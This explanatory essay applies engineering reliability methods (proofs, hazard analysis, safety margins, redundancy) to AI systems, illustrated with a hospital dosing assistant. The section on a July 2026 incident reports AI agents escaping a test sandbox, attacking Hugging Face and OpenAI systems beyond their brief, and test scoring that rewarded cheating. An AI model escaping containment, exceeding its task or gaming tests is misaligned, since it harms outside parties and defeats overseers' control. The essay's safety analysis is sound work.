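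Humphreys made a different objection, that a single error could be serious enough to make us stop calling a program reliable, even if its success rate hardly changes. His example is a facial recognition program that has identified thousands of suspects correctly and then places an innocent person at a crime scene. In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), Durán accepts that this is a real challenge, but replies that such errors happen when one of the indicators of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. People therefore need conditions for suspending or revising their judgement.

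His example is Ariane 5, a European rocket that failed about 37 seconds into a flight. Its engineers had reused a software module that had worked on Ariane 4. The module converted a measure of the rocket's horizontal speed into a format whose largest value is 32,767. Because Ariane 5 flew differently, the measure exceeded that limit, and the resulting error threw the rocket off course.

Durán's reply seems right, but it concedes a good deal to the other side. The module had an excellent record, but that record was no guide to how it would perform on the new rocket, which exceeded a limit the record depended on. To foresee this, the engineers needed to know what the number stood for, how large it could get and how much room the program left for it, not a new theory of computing or rocket flight. The hospital can ask similar questions about the software that passes a patient's weight to the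 assistant's model, but nobody can yet list the corresponding limits inside the model.

### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can give people grounds for depending on a system, separate from a track record or a scientific explanation. Suppose that training has set w to 10 in the network with one parameter, so that it proposes 10 mg for each kilogram of body weight. For any body weight between 19.5 and 20.5 kg, the dose must then lie between 195 and 205 mg. This arithmetic covers every weight in that range, which even a billion tests could not do. People can rely on the proof without knowing why training set w to 10.

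Larger networks are much harder to verify. Many contain units that output zero when their input is negative and pass the input on unchanged when it is positive. Each unit can be in either state, so 30 units have up to 2^30, or about a billion, combinations of states. Verification programs avoid checking every combination by calculating, layer by layer, the highest and lowest values each unit could produce.

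The shortcut can overestimate the range of possible outputs. Suppose two units always produce the same number as each other, somewhere between 0 and 10, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only the limits of each unit has to allow for anything from −10 to 10. In a network with many layers, this overestimate can grow until the program cannot prove a true statement.

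In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues reported that much of the work on verifying neural networks concerned local robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. The available methods could handle only a limited number of neurons, or changes to only a limited number of input values. Verifying ordinary software was already difficult at several thousand lines of code, and modern networks typically have millions or billions of neurons. They thought large language models made the situation worse.

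A faster verification program would not help with the other difficulty they described, the lack of a specification. Local robustness is convenient to prove because it is easy to define, but it isn't what a hospital wants to know. A network that proposes ten times the correct dose for every weight near 20 kg is still locally robust there. With written notes, some small changes *should* alter the answer, such as inserting "not" before "allergic". A useful specification would have to separate changes that matter medically from those that don't, which is a large part of what the model is supposed to learn.

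As Littlewood and Strigini stress, even a correct proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description can differ from the real thing. The hospital could add a simple software check after the model to block any dose above 15 mg per kilogram of recorded weight, and programmers could prove that the check works whatever the model proposes. When the records switch to pounds, the 20 kg child has a recorded weight of 44, so the limit becomes 660 mg, or 33 mg per actual kilogram. The wrong dose of 440 mg then passes even though the proof is still valid, because the proof covers the recorded number rather than the child's actual weight.

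Bensalem and colleagues concluded that existing methods could not provide the guarantees people wanted. They proposed aiming for statistical guarantees, worked out first for the AI component and then extended to the whole system. This is a reasonable aim, but it again requires representative trials, and the number of trials limits what they can show.

### Which claims need which understanding

People who think understanding is unnecessary often point out that we rely on other people without it. A hospital, for example, trusts its pharmacists without examining their neurons. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), a paper about the security of AI agents, gives several reasons why this comparison is misleading. A colleague who approves something can be questioned and punished, but nobody is responsible for an AI system's approval unless an organisation assigns responsibility. AI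 systems produce work faster than reviewers can absorb it. Outsiders can steer AI systems by planting text in the documents they read. People also tend to admit when they are unsure, while an AI system's confidence is only weakly related to whether it is right.

Dykstra regards partial understanding as permanent, and he sets conditions for making it accountable rather than concluding that people should wait until they understand everything. Those who rely on a system should state its scope and their assumptions, keep evidence that others can inspect, name who is responsible and record what they still don't know. They must also be able to act on what they know and keep it up to date as the system changes. In one of his examples, a claim about an automatic insulin pump that was true last month may be false after an AI-assisted software update.

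Simon and colleagues make a broader case for theory. They argue that powerful AI will probably need some form of regulation and that "it is difficult to regulate a technology that we cannot clearly describe". They hope a theory would identify the variables regulators should watch, as inspectors watched the wall thickness of boilers. That is a strong reason to pursue the research, but it doesn't mean a hospital must wait for the results before using a dosing assistant under narrow conditions.

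The necessity argument fails for some claims and succeeds for others, because different claims call for different kinds of knowledge:

| Claim about the assistant | Grounds that could support it | What people have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 dangerous proposal in 100,000 for this version, on these wards | 300,000 checked proposals without one | Which patients and drugs the sample represents |
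| The same rate after a new release or on a new ward | A fresh count, or a sound reason why the change doesn't matter | What the old result depended on |
| No dose above 15 mg per kilogram of recorded weight | A proof about a few lines of ordinary software | What the recorded weight means and where it comes from |
| Good behaviour in situations that don't resemble tests | Checks during real use, and perhaps evidence from inside the model | Whether the model can tell the difference, and what it does then |
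| Fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours | Strong grounds from the design, as well as testing | How the system can fail, in detail |

Only the last two rows come close to requiring knowledge of the mechanism, which the argument demands. Even there, an explanation of why training works so well would be of limited use unless people could also learn from it how a particular model goes wrong. The hospital needs no theory of neural networks for the claim about 1 in 100,000, but it does need people who know its patients, its software and the limits of its sample, and who will notice when one of these changes.

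## Stating what a system must do and finding its hazards

Staff can tell that an important condition has changed only if someone has written down what the system must do and what it depends on. When the hospital's records switched from kilograms to pounds, staff would have known what to recheck if a document had linked the unit of weight to the size of a dose. Engineers in older industries write such documents routinely.

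### From a purpose to a test

The assistant's purpose, that patients get the right dose, is too vague to check. A requirement is narrower, for example that no child may get an overdose because the system has the wrong body weight. A specification turns the requirement into conditions that a person or a program can check. Every weight must come with a unit, the software must convert pounds to kilograms, and it must reject any weight that is implausible for the patient's age.

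Engineers then trace each requirement, which means recording the part of the design that meets it and the test that shows it does. Part of the hospital's record might look like this:

| Requirement | Design element | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No overdose because of a wrong weight | Software that reads and converts weights | Enter 44 lb and confirm that the system uses 20 kg |
| No drug to which the patient is allergic | Check of every proposal against the allergy list | Enter a penicillin allergy and confirm that the system blocks penicillin |
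| No dose without a pharmacist's confirmation | Confirmation screen | Try to release an unconfirmed dose and make sure the system refuses |

Engineers can trace the record from requirements to tests and from design elements back to requirements. If a requirement has no test, nobody knows whether the system meets it. If a design element serves no requirement, either it is unnecessary or someone forgot to write the requirement down. When the supplier of the records software announces a new version, an engineer can look up everything that uses body weight and repeat the related tests before the first patient arrives.

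*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, distinguishes verification, in which engineers check that they built the system to its specification, from validation, in which they check that it suits its purpose. The hospital's system, if built to the specification that omitted allergies, could pass every verification test. The hospital would discover the omission only through validation or after a patient was injured.

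### Where learning breaks the chain

As in ordinary engineering, developers can derive a model's requirements from those of the system around it. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car for use in the UK, which needs a model that can classify British road signs. But nobody can fully specify what a stop sign looks like to a camera from every angle and in every kind of weather, or list every phrase in a patient's notes that hints at an allergy. That is why people use neural networks for such tasks instead of writing the function by hand.

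The training data therefore stand in for the specification. The National Academies point out that this specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers have to assume that the network behaves sensibly on inputs that fall between its examples. The data can also teach a network things that nobody intended. One network meant to tell bears from dogs treated background snow as evidence of a bear.

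Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, accepts that "we have no explicit specification of correctness" for such a model, but thinks engineers can still detect bad behaviour. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, a lecture, proposes comparing the network with a straight line drawn between two neighbouring training examples, x₁ and x₂:

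gap = largest value of | f(a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂) − (a·f(x₁) + (1 − a)·f(x₂)) |

Here f is the network's output, and a runs from 0 to 1 to cover every point between the two examples. Suppose a network proposes 100 mg for a child of 10 kg and 200 mg for a child of 20 kg. The straight line between them gives 150 mg at 15 kg. If the network proposes 290 mg there, the gap is at least 140 mg. The engineers would ask a pharmacist for the correct dose at 15 kg, add it to the training data, retrain the network and search again until they found no more large gaps.

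This works well for body weight, but there is no halfway point between "allergic" and "not allergic". Dietterich says the comparison has to use meaningful quantities, such as the speeds and positions of vehicles, instead of raw pixels, and that available methods for finding the largest gap may not scale. A large gap may also be correct. If doctors halve a dose once a kidney test falls below a certain value, the network's output should jump at that value.

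### Repairing the specification

Engineers can reduce what the specification has to cover by defining the conditions the system may operate in, called its operational domain, and giving the system a way to detect when it has left them. The hospital can do much of this with ordinary software that checks each patient's age, ward and drug against a list. Other limits are harder to enforce. A driver-assistance system meant only for good weather may need a camera and a learned model to recognise fog, and that model will make mistakes too.

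Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the assistant's 1,000 proposals a day are for patients outside its domain, in ways that only a learned detector could pick up. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would raise about 10 correct alarms and 50 false ones a day, and miss one patient every ten days. If engineers make it more sensitive, it will miss fewer patients but give the pharmacists more false alarms.

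Engineers then divide the domain into scenarios. Dietterich's example is a lorry on a motorway when another vehicle cuts in from the left. The engineers list what could happen, such as a collision or the lorry leaving the road. They set an acceptable risk of one death in 100 million hours and choose measures to stay within it, such as keeping a minimum distance and slowing down when another vehicle overtakes. They use these measures to derive requirements for the lorry's perception, steering, brakes and even brake lights, and only some of these requirements concern a learned model. They then test the requirements in simulation and on the road.

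Each scenario also needs its own data. Developers usually gather data from as many sources as possible, and much of it was collected for other purposes. Dietterich objects that this doesn't ensure good coverage of the domain, and that learning theory's statistical guarantees apply only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. In the scenario approach, engineers decide how many examples each scenario needs and how those examples should vary. They train the model on increasingly large samples, plot its error and extend the curve to estimate how much data they need to reach a target error.

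Suppose the error rate for infants is 2% with 10,000 examples and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. To cut it to 0.5%, the developers would need 160,000 examples, 16 times as many. A hospital that treats 500 infants a year can't collect that many, so it would have to pool its data with other hospitals or leave infants to the pharmacists. The National Academies treat the target as a trade-off between the cost of data and the cost of coping with errors elsewhere in the design.

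Engineers can also search for scenarios that make the model fail. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a tool that takes a recorded drive, changes how nearby vehicles move, and keeps the change that causes the most trouble in simulation. This increased collisions by 376%. After the researchers retrained the system on the new cases, the collision rate fell to 17.7%. That is still very high, but the cases were far more dangerous than normal traffic.

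A test full of hard cases overstates the risk in ordinary use, so statisticians weight each result:

weight = share of such cases in real use ÷ share of such cases in the test

Suppose infants with failing kidneys make up 1 in 1,000 patients but half of a 1,000-case test. Each error the assistant makes on these infants has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002. If it gets 10 of the 500 cases wrong, those errors add 10 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or 2 in 100,000, to its overall failure rate. A random sample of 1,000 patients would include about one such infant and would probably show none of these errors.

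However, if 500 tests on the other patients find no failures, the 3 ÷ n rule implies only that the failure rate for those patients is probably below 0.6%. The method saves effort when engineers can find where the failures are. In one of Dietterich's examples, a guided search tested a runway-detection program and put 57.2% of its test cases in regions where the program failed, compared with 0.6% for random sampling.

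Engineers can also write requirements for the whole system and accept that the model will sometimes be wrong. If a car's vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that the car slow down and move closer until it can. If a patient's recorded weight looks doubtful, the hospital might require a nurse to weigh the patient before anyone gives a weight-based dose. Engineers can trace that requirement to a piece of software and test it, even though they can't specify the model.

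None of these repairs deals fully with situations that nobody has listed. The National Academies want every learned component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. But networks learn only the features they need for their training task, and may represent a new kind of object as if it were a familiar one. Dietterich shows this with a network trained on six kinds of image, which represented many images of four new kinds as if they were familiar. Engineers can test a detector on novelties they know about, but they can't check before deployment whether future ones will be similar. The National Academies conclude that current learned components don't meet safety-critical standards.

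### What remains for a general-purpose model

The company that sells the hospital its model can't do most of this analysis. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that earlier AI agents had narrow uses, such as playing chess, whereas agents built on large language models can attempt a very wide range of tasks. If customers use a model for drug doses, tax returns and poetry, its developer can't list every scenario or work out how much data each one needs.

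The builder of a particular system, such as the hospital, therefore has to do much of the work, even though it may have little influence over the model's training data.

The developer can still specify what an agent may do without knowing the right answer to every request. Pan and colleagues suggest writing a procedure, like one for a junior operator, that lists the tools and targets the agent may use, the actions it must not take, when it should stop or ask for help, and which steps a person must confirm. Engineers then have to turn the procedure into permissions and checks that the agent can't switch off. For example, they can specify and test that the assistant may read records on six wards but may not change them. An assistant could obey that rule and still propose a fatal dose, so the hospital would also need its other safeguards.

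### Two ways of looking for hazards

People can write requirements only for dangers they have thought of. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for states of a system that could lead to harm, along with their causes and consequences. For example, a tenfold overdose on the pharmacist's screen is a hazard, and it leads to harm if the pharmacist is too tired to notice it.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and ask how each could fail. Three rows for the hospital might be:

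| Part | How it could fail | Effect | How staff could notice | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to patient records | Sends pounds labelled as kilograms | Weight-based doses are 2.2 times too high | The weight is implausible for the patient's age | Block implausible weights until a nurse checks them |
| Drug database | Contains a withdrawn recommendation | The assistant proposes an outdated dose | The entry has an old review date | Reject entries past their review date |
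| Model | Overlooks an allergy in a doctor's note | The assistant proposes a dangerous drug | The pharmacist reads the note | Check every drug against a separate allergy list |

Engineers often score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. This can mislead them into fixing a frequent nuisance (3 × 8 × 2 = 48) before a rare but fatal failure (10 × 1 × 3 = 30).

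The model is also hard to analyse. Engineers know the main ways a bolt can break, but the failure "proposes a wrong dose" covers thousands of different mistakes, and nobody can list the calculations that produce them.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) from a different view of accidents. She treats safety as a problem of control, because accidents can happen even when every part works. An STPA has four steps:

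1. Decide which losses are unacceptable and which hazards could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands, what they control and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether a hazard could arise because someone fails to give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

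At the hospital, the loss is serious harm to a patient and the hazard is an unsafe dose that is ready for a nurse to give. Suppose the assistant proposes a dose at 9:00 using last night's kidney test. At 9:05 the laboratory reports that the patient's kidneys are failing. The screen updates every ten minutes, as its specification requires, so at 9:07 the pharmacist checks the dose against the old result and confirms it. The assistant, laboratory, screen and pharmacist have all done what they were supposed to do. Confirming a dose is one of the system's commands, and doing so after a new result has made the dose dangerous is an unsafe control action. The hospital could prevent this by requiring every new result to cancel any proposal based on an older one.

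Another command comes from the managers, who decide how many proposals each pharmacist checks. Suppose pharmacists reject fewer proposals each month, and the managers respond by cutting the number on duty from four to two. In an eight-hour shift, the time available for each proposal falls from about 115 seconds to 58. If rejections fell only because pharmacists had stopped checking closely, cutting staff is an unsafe control action, because it weakens a check that needed strengthening. The managers could prevent this by first planting errors among the proposals and measuring how many the pharmacists catch, as long as software stops the planted doses from reaching a nurse.

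An imaginative FMEA team might find both problems by treating the pharmacists and managers as parts, but STPA prompts analysts to look for such problems. STPA depends heavily on the diagram, however. If the analysts leave out a controller or a link, they won't examine its commands.

### Trying the methods on AI

Researchers have applied both methods to AI for several years. Rismani and colleagues compared them in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) and used them in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) to look for social and ethical risks in the development of text-to-image software. Studies of people in the industry had suggested that safety engineering could make the search for such risks more systematic, but that companies would have to change how they worked.

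The leading AI companies had apparently made little of that change by 2025. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but did not describe a systematic method for finding hazards. He applied STPA to a published scenario in which a company uses an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. He concluded that the method could identify causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. Because he worked from a written scenario, his analysis can't show how often those causes would matter in practice.

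Mylius also cites a Google pilot study that used STPA to improve the reliability of a service. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is stronger evidence that the method is useful, although it relies on Google's judgement in hindsight.

In a broader study from June 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues analysed an imaginary AI developer that uses an agent to write code for its own systems. They based its safeguards on real companies' public documents. They combined STPA with two related methods, and decided against FMEA because it catalogues the failures of individual components.

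When they checked the published governance arrangements for completeness, they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents named someone who could expand a model's deployment early but nobody who could restrict it. Using STPA, they identified eight hazards, including safeguards too weak for the model's abilities and an agent that works faster than people can detect and stop a problem. They used the remaining method to study how ordinary variations in people's work can add up. They found that several safeguards could weaken together as staff granted exceptions, removed alarms that had never caught anything and reviewed more code in the same time. As with the hospital managers' mistake, this can happen without any part failing.

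Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They also warn that their list may be skewed or incomplete, because they used one copy of a language model to draft about 250 detailed scenarios and another to group them into about 30 types. They chose not to rank the hazards, because they had no operating data from which to estimate how likely or serious each one was. A developer would have to rank them before deciding what to fix first.

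Pan and colleagues extended FMEA instead of replacing it. They sort AI failures into four levels, shown here with invented hospital examples:

| Level | What goes wrong | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | A model, data source or tool produces a bad result | The model misreads an allergy |
| Operational loop | The agent's cycle of checking, acting and stopping breaks down | The drug database doesn't respond, and the assistant proposes a dose without checking it |
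| Agentic conduct | The agent exceeds its authority or breaks a rule | The assistant deletes a warning from a patient's record |
| Network and governance | Several agents, or the arrangements for overseeing them, fail | A second assistant approves doses using the first one's faulty summary, and nobody is responsible for checking either |

A single incident can involve more than one level. The levels also extend the analysis well beyond broken parts, which makes this version of FMEA more like STPA. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed.

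Evidence from real software supports this wider view. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) collected 13,602 resolved problem reports and code changes from 40 software projects and examined 385 faults by hand. It found that failures rarely stayed within one component, so an engineer who studied each part separately would miss much of how they spread.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. They attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's technical report describes these actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test tasks. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*,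 about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some said it was outside their brief but took part anyway, and a few refused.

A conventional FMEA would probably have listed the isolated environment as a part and "fails to contain an agent" as one of its failures. It would have been less likely to cover the agents' conduct, because an agent that will do anything to get the answer may appear to be working properly. Pan and colleagues' table includes failed containment during an evaluation, with reduced safeguards as a cause. But they wrote it after the incident and cite such cases, so it can't count as a prediction.

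Carlucci and colleagues' list is a fairer test because they published it the month before. Their unsafe control actions include an agent running commands beyond the scope of its task and a safety team shutting an agent down too late, and both fit what happened. ITWeb reports that Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but that the agents then attacked OpenAI's infrastructure and continued until OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity on 19 July.

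STPA therefore listed the hazard, but in very general terms. "Exceeds its scope" would fit almost any misbehaving agent. Carlucci and colleagues were studying everyday coding work, not tests with safeguards switched off. All six losses they defined were to the developer, so harm to another company would count only indirectly, for example by damaging the developer's reputation. Their diagram also had only one agent, so analysts had no reason to ask what 1,200 agents might do together.

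A general hazard can still lead to a useful requirement. Carlucci and colleagues derived a rule that the system must slow an agent down or hold back its output if it works faster than its overseers can detect and stop a problem. OpenAI concludes in its report that the guardrails it uses in its products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Requiring that kind of monitoring during tests might therefore have exposed the problem earlier, even if other safeguards had to be off.

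The test's specification deserved its own analysis. ITWeb reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), which relays a report by Fortune, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors examined the scoring. They found that an agent that couldn't answer got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Knox thinks this probably contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of the incident.

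An analyst using STPA would ask what could happen if an agent failed to report that it was stuck. This leads to a requirement that engineers could trace and test: an agent that reports it can't solve a task within the rules must score higher than one that breaks the rules.

There had also been warnings. OpenAI's report records that agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. Dietterich treats anomalies and near misses as evidence of new ways to fail, and argues that design is never finished. Once agents had communicated with one another in May, a diagram showing only one agent was out of date.

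## Safety margins, redundancy and independent failures

Hazard analysis covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Engineers allow for the others by making things stronger than their calculations require, and they express the margin as a factor of safety:

factor of safety = capacity ÷ expected load

The load is what a structure has to bear in normal use, and the capacity is the load at which it fails. In the boiler with walls 12 mm thick, the stress was 50 newtons per square millimetre. If its steel breaks at 400, its factor of safety is 8. (All the boiler and hospital figures here are illustrative.)

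### What a margin covers

Part of the margin covers variation that engineers can measure, such as differences in strength between steel plates and changes in a boiler's pressure. If the weakest plate in a thousand breaks at 340 and the pressure sometimes rises 10% above normal, a factor of about 1.3 is enough.

The rest covers what the designer doesn't know. The stress formula treats the boiler as a perfect cylinder and leaves out the rivet holes, where the stress is higher. The designer also doesn't know how well the owner will maintain the boiler. If rust removes half the thickness of the walls, the factor falls from 8 to 4 and the boiler still holds, even if the designer never thought about rust.

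But the ratio is meaningful only if engineers know that load and capacity are measured on the same scale, and that the material fails because the load is too large, so that a plate that holds at 100 will also hold at 50. They also need to know that the samples they break in the laboratory resemble the plates in the boiler. Even then, the margin protects only against the kind of failure they calculated. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was strong enough for its traffic, but wind destroyed it by making the roadway twist.

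### Load and capacity for a model

For a language model, the load might be the length of a task and the capacity its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model in the earlier example has a two-hour horizon, so its safety factor on a one-minute task is 120, yet it still fails about once in 120 attempts. A sound boiler with a safety factor of 8 hardly ever bursts at its normal pressure. For the model to fail only once in 100,000 attempts, the task would have to take a skilled person less than a tenth of a second.

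Developers could also set a margin on the amount of text a model accepts at once, since they know the limit exactly and can stay well below it. This ensures that a patient's notes will fit, but not that the model's output will take account of an allergy recorded on page 40. Local robustness, which means that small changes to the input don't change the output, doesn't ensure a correct answer either, because a network can give the same wrong dose for all of those inputs.

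Pan and colleagues adapt the stress test to AI. Engineers would reword requests, break tools or corrupt an agent's memory, and watch how the agent's performance declines. Such tests can show whether a system fails gradually or suddenly, and whether anyone notices in time. But AI does not yet have a measure equivalent to the breaking strength of steel. No single number combines the effects of a reworded request and a broken tool, and a model that copes with each may fail when they occur together.

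The hospital can still find a margin outside the model. If it normally gives a drug at 10 mg per kilogram, and the most cautious estimate of the dangerous dose is 30 mg per kilogram, the drug has a safety factor of 3. When the records switched to pounds, the assistant proposed 22 mg per kilogram for the 20 kg child. If a nurse had given that dose, this margin would probably have protected the child, even though nobody had foreseen the mistake. This is a good reason to start the assistant on drugs with wide margins and leave the others to pharmacists.

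### Two checkers

Engineers also use redundancy, which means giving the same job to more than one component so that the system still works if one fails. Suppose the hospital adds two automated checkers that each miss 1 in 100 dangerous doses. A dangerous dose gets through only if both miss it. If they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, the chance that both miss a given dangerous dose is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

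Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses have a shared cause. Both checkers might read the patient's weight from the same faulty record, for example. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance that both miss a dangerous dose is then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081

or about 1 in 925, some eleven times worse. If the assistant proposed one dangerous dose a day, independent checkers would let one through about every 27 years, and these would let one through about every two and a half years.

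| Share of each checker's misses with a shared cause | Dangerous doses that both miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Even a 1% share of common failures roughly doubles the miss rate. Adding more checkers helps little, because a third that reads the same record improves the rate only from 1 in 925 to about 1 in 1,000. Three fully independent checkers would miss 1 in a million.

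Checkers can also fail together without sharing any part, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose 90% of dangerous doses are easy to spot, and each checker misses 1 in 1,000 of these. The other 10% are hard, and each checker misses 9.1% of them. Each checker still misses 1 in 100 overall. But even if their misses are independent within each group, two checkers both miss about 1 in 1,200 dangerous doses, and nearly all of those are hard cases.

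### Twenty-seven programs

Some computer engineers hoped that redundancy would make software more reliable. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on 1 input in 100, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input only about 1 time in 3,400.

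In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

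Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the million tests, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

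Several programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. Others considered only one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. Programmers shared mistakes with people at the other university as well as their own, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

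The experiment used one fairly small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts. They did not claim that it was useless, or that their result would hold for every program. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that tests cannot justify assuming independence for the most critical software, where failures have to be extremely rare, because joint failures would be too rare to count.

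*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the same specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the next million. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 115. Many of the agents had calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the model or the programming language often made no difference, and some programs in different languages failed on exactly the same tests.

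Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that voting is useful. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other two programs in its group outvote its errors. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, nearly as often as a typical faulty program, because at least two of their three members had the same fault.

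### When language models agree on a wrong answer

A hospital might use a second language model, perhaps from a different company, to check the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On one collection of questions, with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

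Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. A hospital that replaces both models with better ones may therefore get fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be identical.

Random choice is a generous baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people fall for them too. The 60% also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it can't replace the 10% in the two-checker example. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that takes account of how often models fail together:

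shared failure = both wrong with the same answer ÷ at least one wrong

Suppose two models each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong. They both miss 10 of the same questions, and they give the same wrong answer to 6 of those 10. Kim's measure divides the 6 by the 10 questions both models got wrong, which gives 60%. The other measure divides the 6 by the 30 questions at least one model got wrong, which gives 20%.

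Matching wrong answers matter most when engineers compare two versions to detect a fault rather than using a vote to override it. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. The hospital could similarly have a pharmacist calculate the dose whenever two models disagreed. This would catch two different wrong doses but not two identical ones. A dose can take many more values than a multiple-choice answer, so wrong doses would rarely match by chance. But two models that both misread 20 kg as 44 kg would probably propose the same 440 mg dose.

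A larger group of models may still make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors probably explain much of the gap, since a majority vote of 15 independent voters who are each right 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time. Weak models can also lower a vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

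The way people run a model can also create shared errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when each answer was drawn independently. A link appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. One misleading example in the assistant's standing instructions could therefore make many of its proposed doses wrong on the same day. The hospital would then be wrong to count 1,000 proposals as 1,000 independent trials.

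Shared errors also make accuracy harder to measure. Developers often have one model grade another, and Kim and colleagues found that the graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. A grader accepts a wrong answer if it has made the same mistake. If the assistant's supplier tested it this way, the hospital would need to have pharmacists recheck a sample of the graded answers.

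Pan and colleagues advise engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of AI components without evidence that the components fail independently. They cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. They also point out that an agent adds little if it only reprocesses what an earlier agent has seen. By this reasoning, a simple program that reads the patient's weight directly from the ward's scales may be a better second checker than another advanced model that reads the same record.

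### A simple guard

To keep failures independent, hardware designers look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent this. One way to do the same for AI is to have a simple component control what the complicated one is allowed to do.

Traditional engineering requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider this infeasible for AI, so they recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with a hierarchy of simpler systems, some of which engineers can check thoroughly. Nuclear plants work on a similar principle. A complicated control system runs the reactor from day to day, and a separate, simpler system shuts it down if a reading such as the temperature passes a limit.

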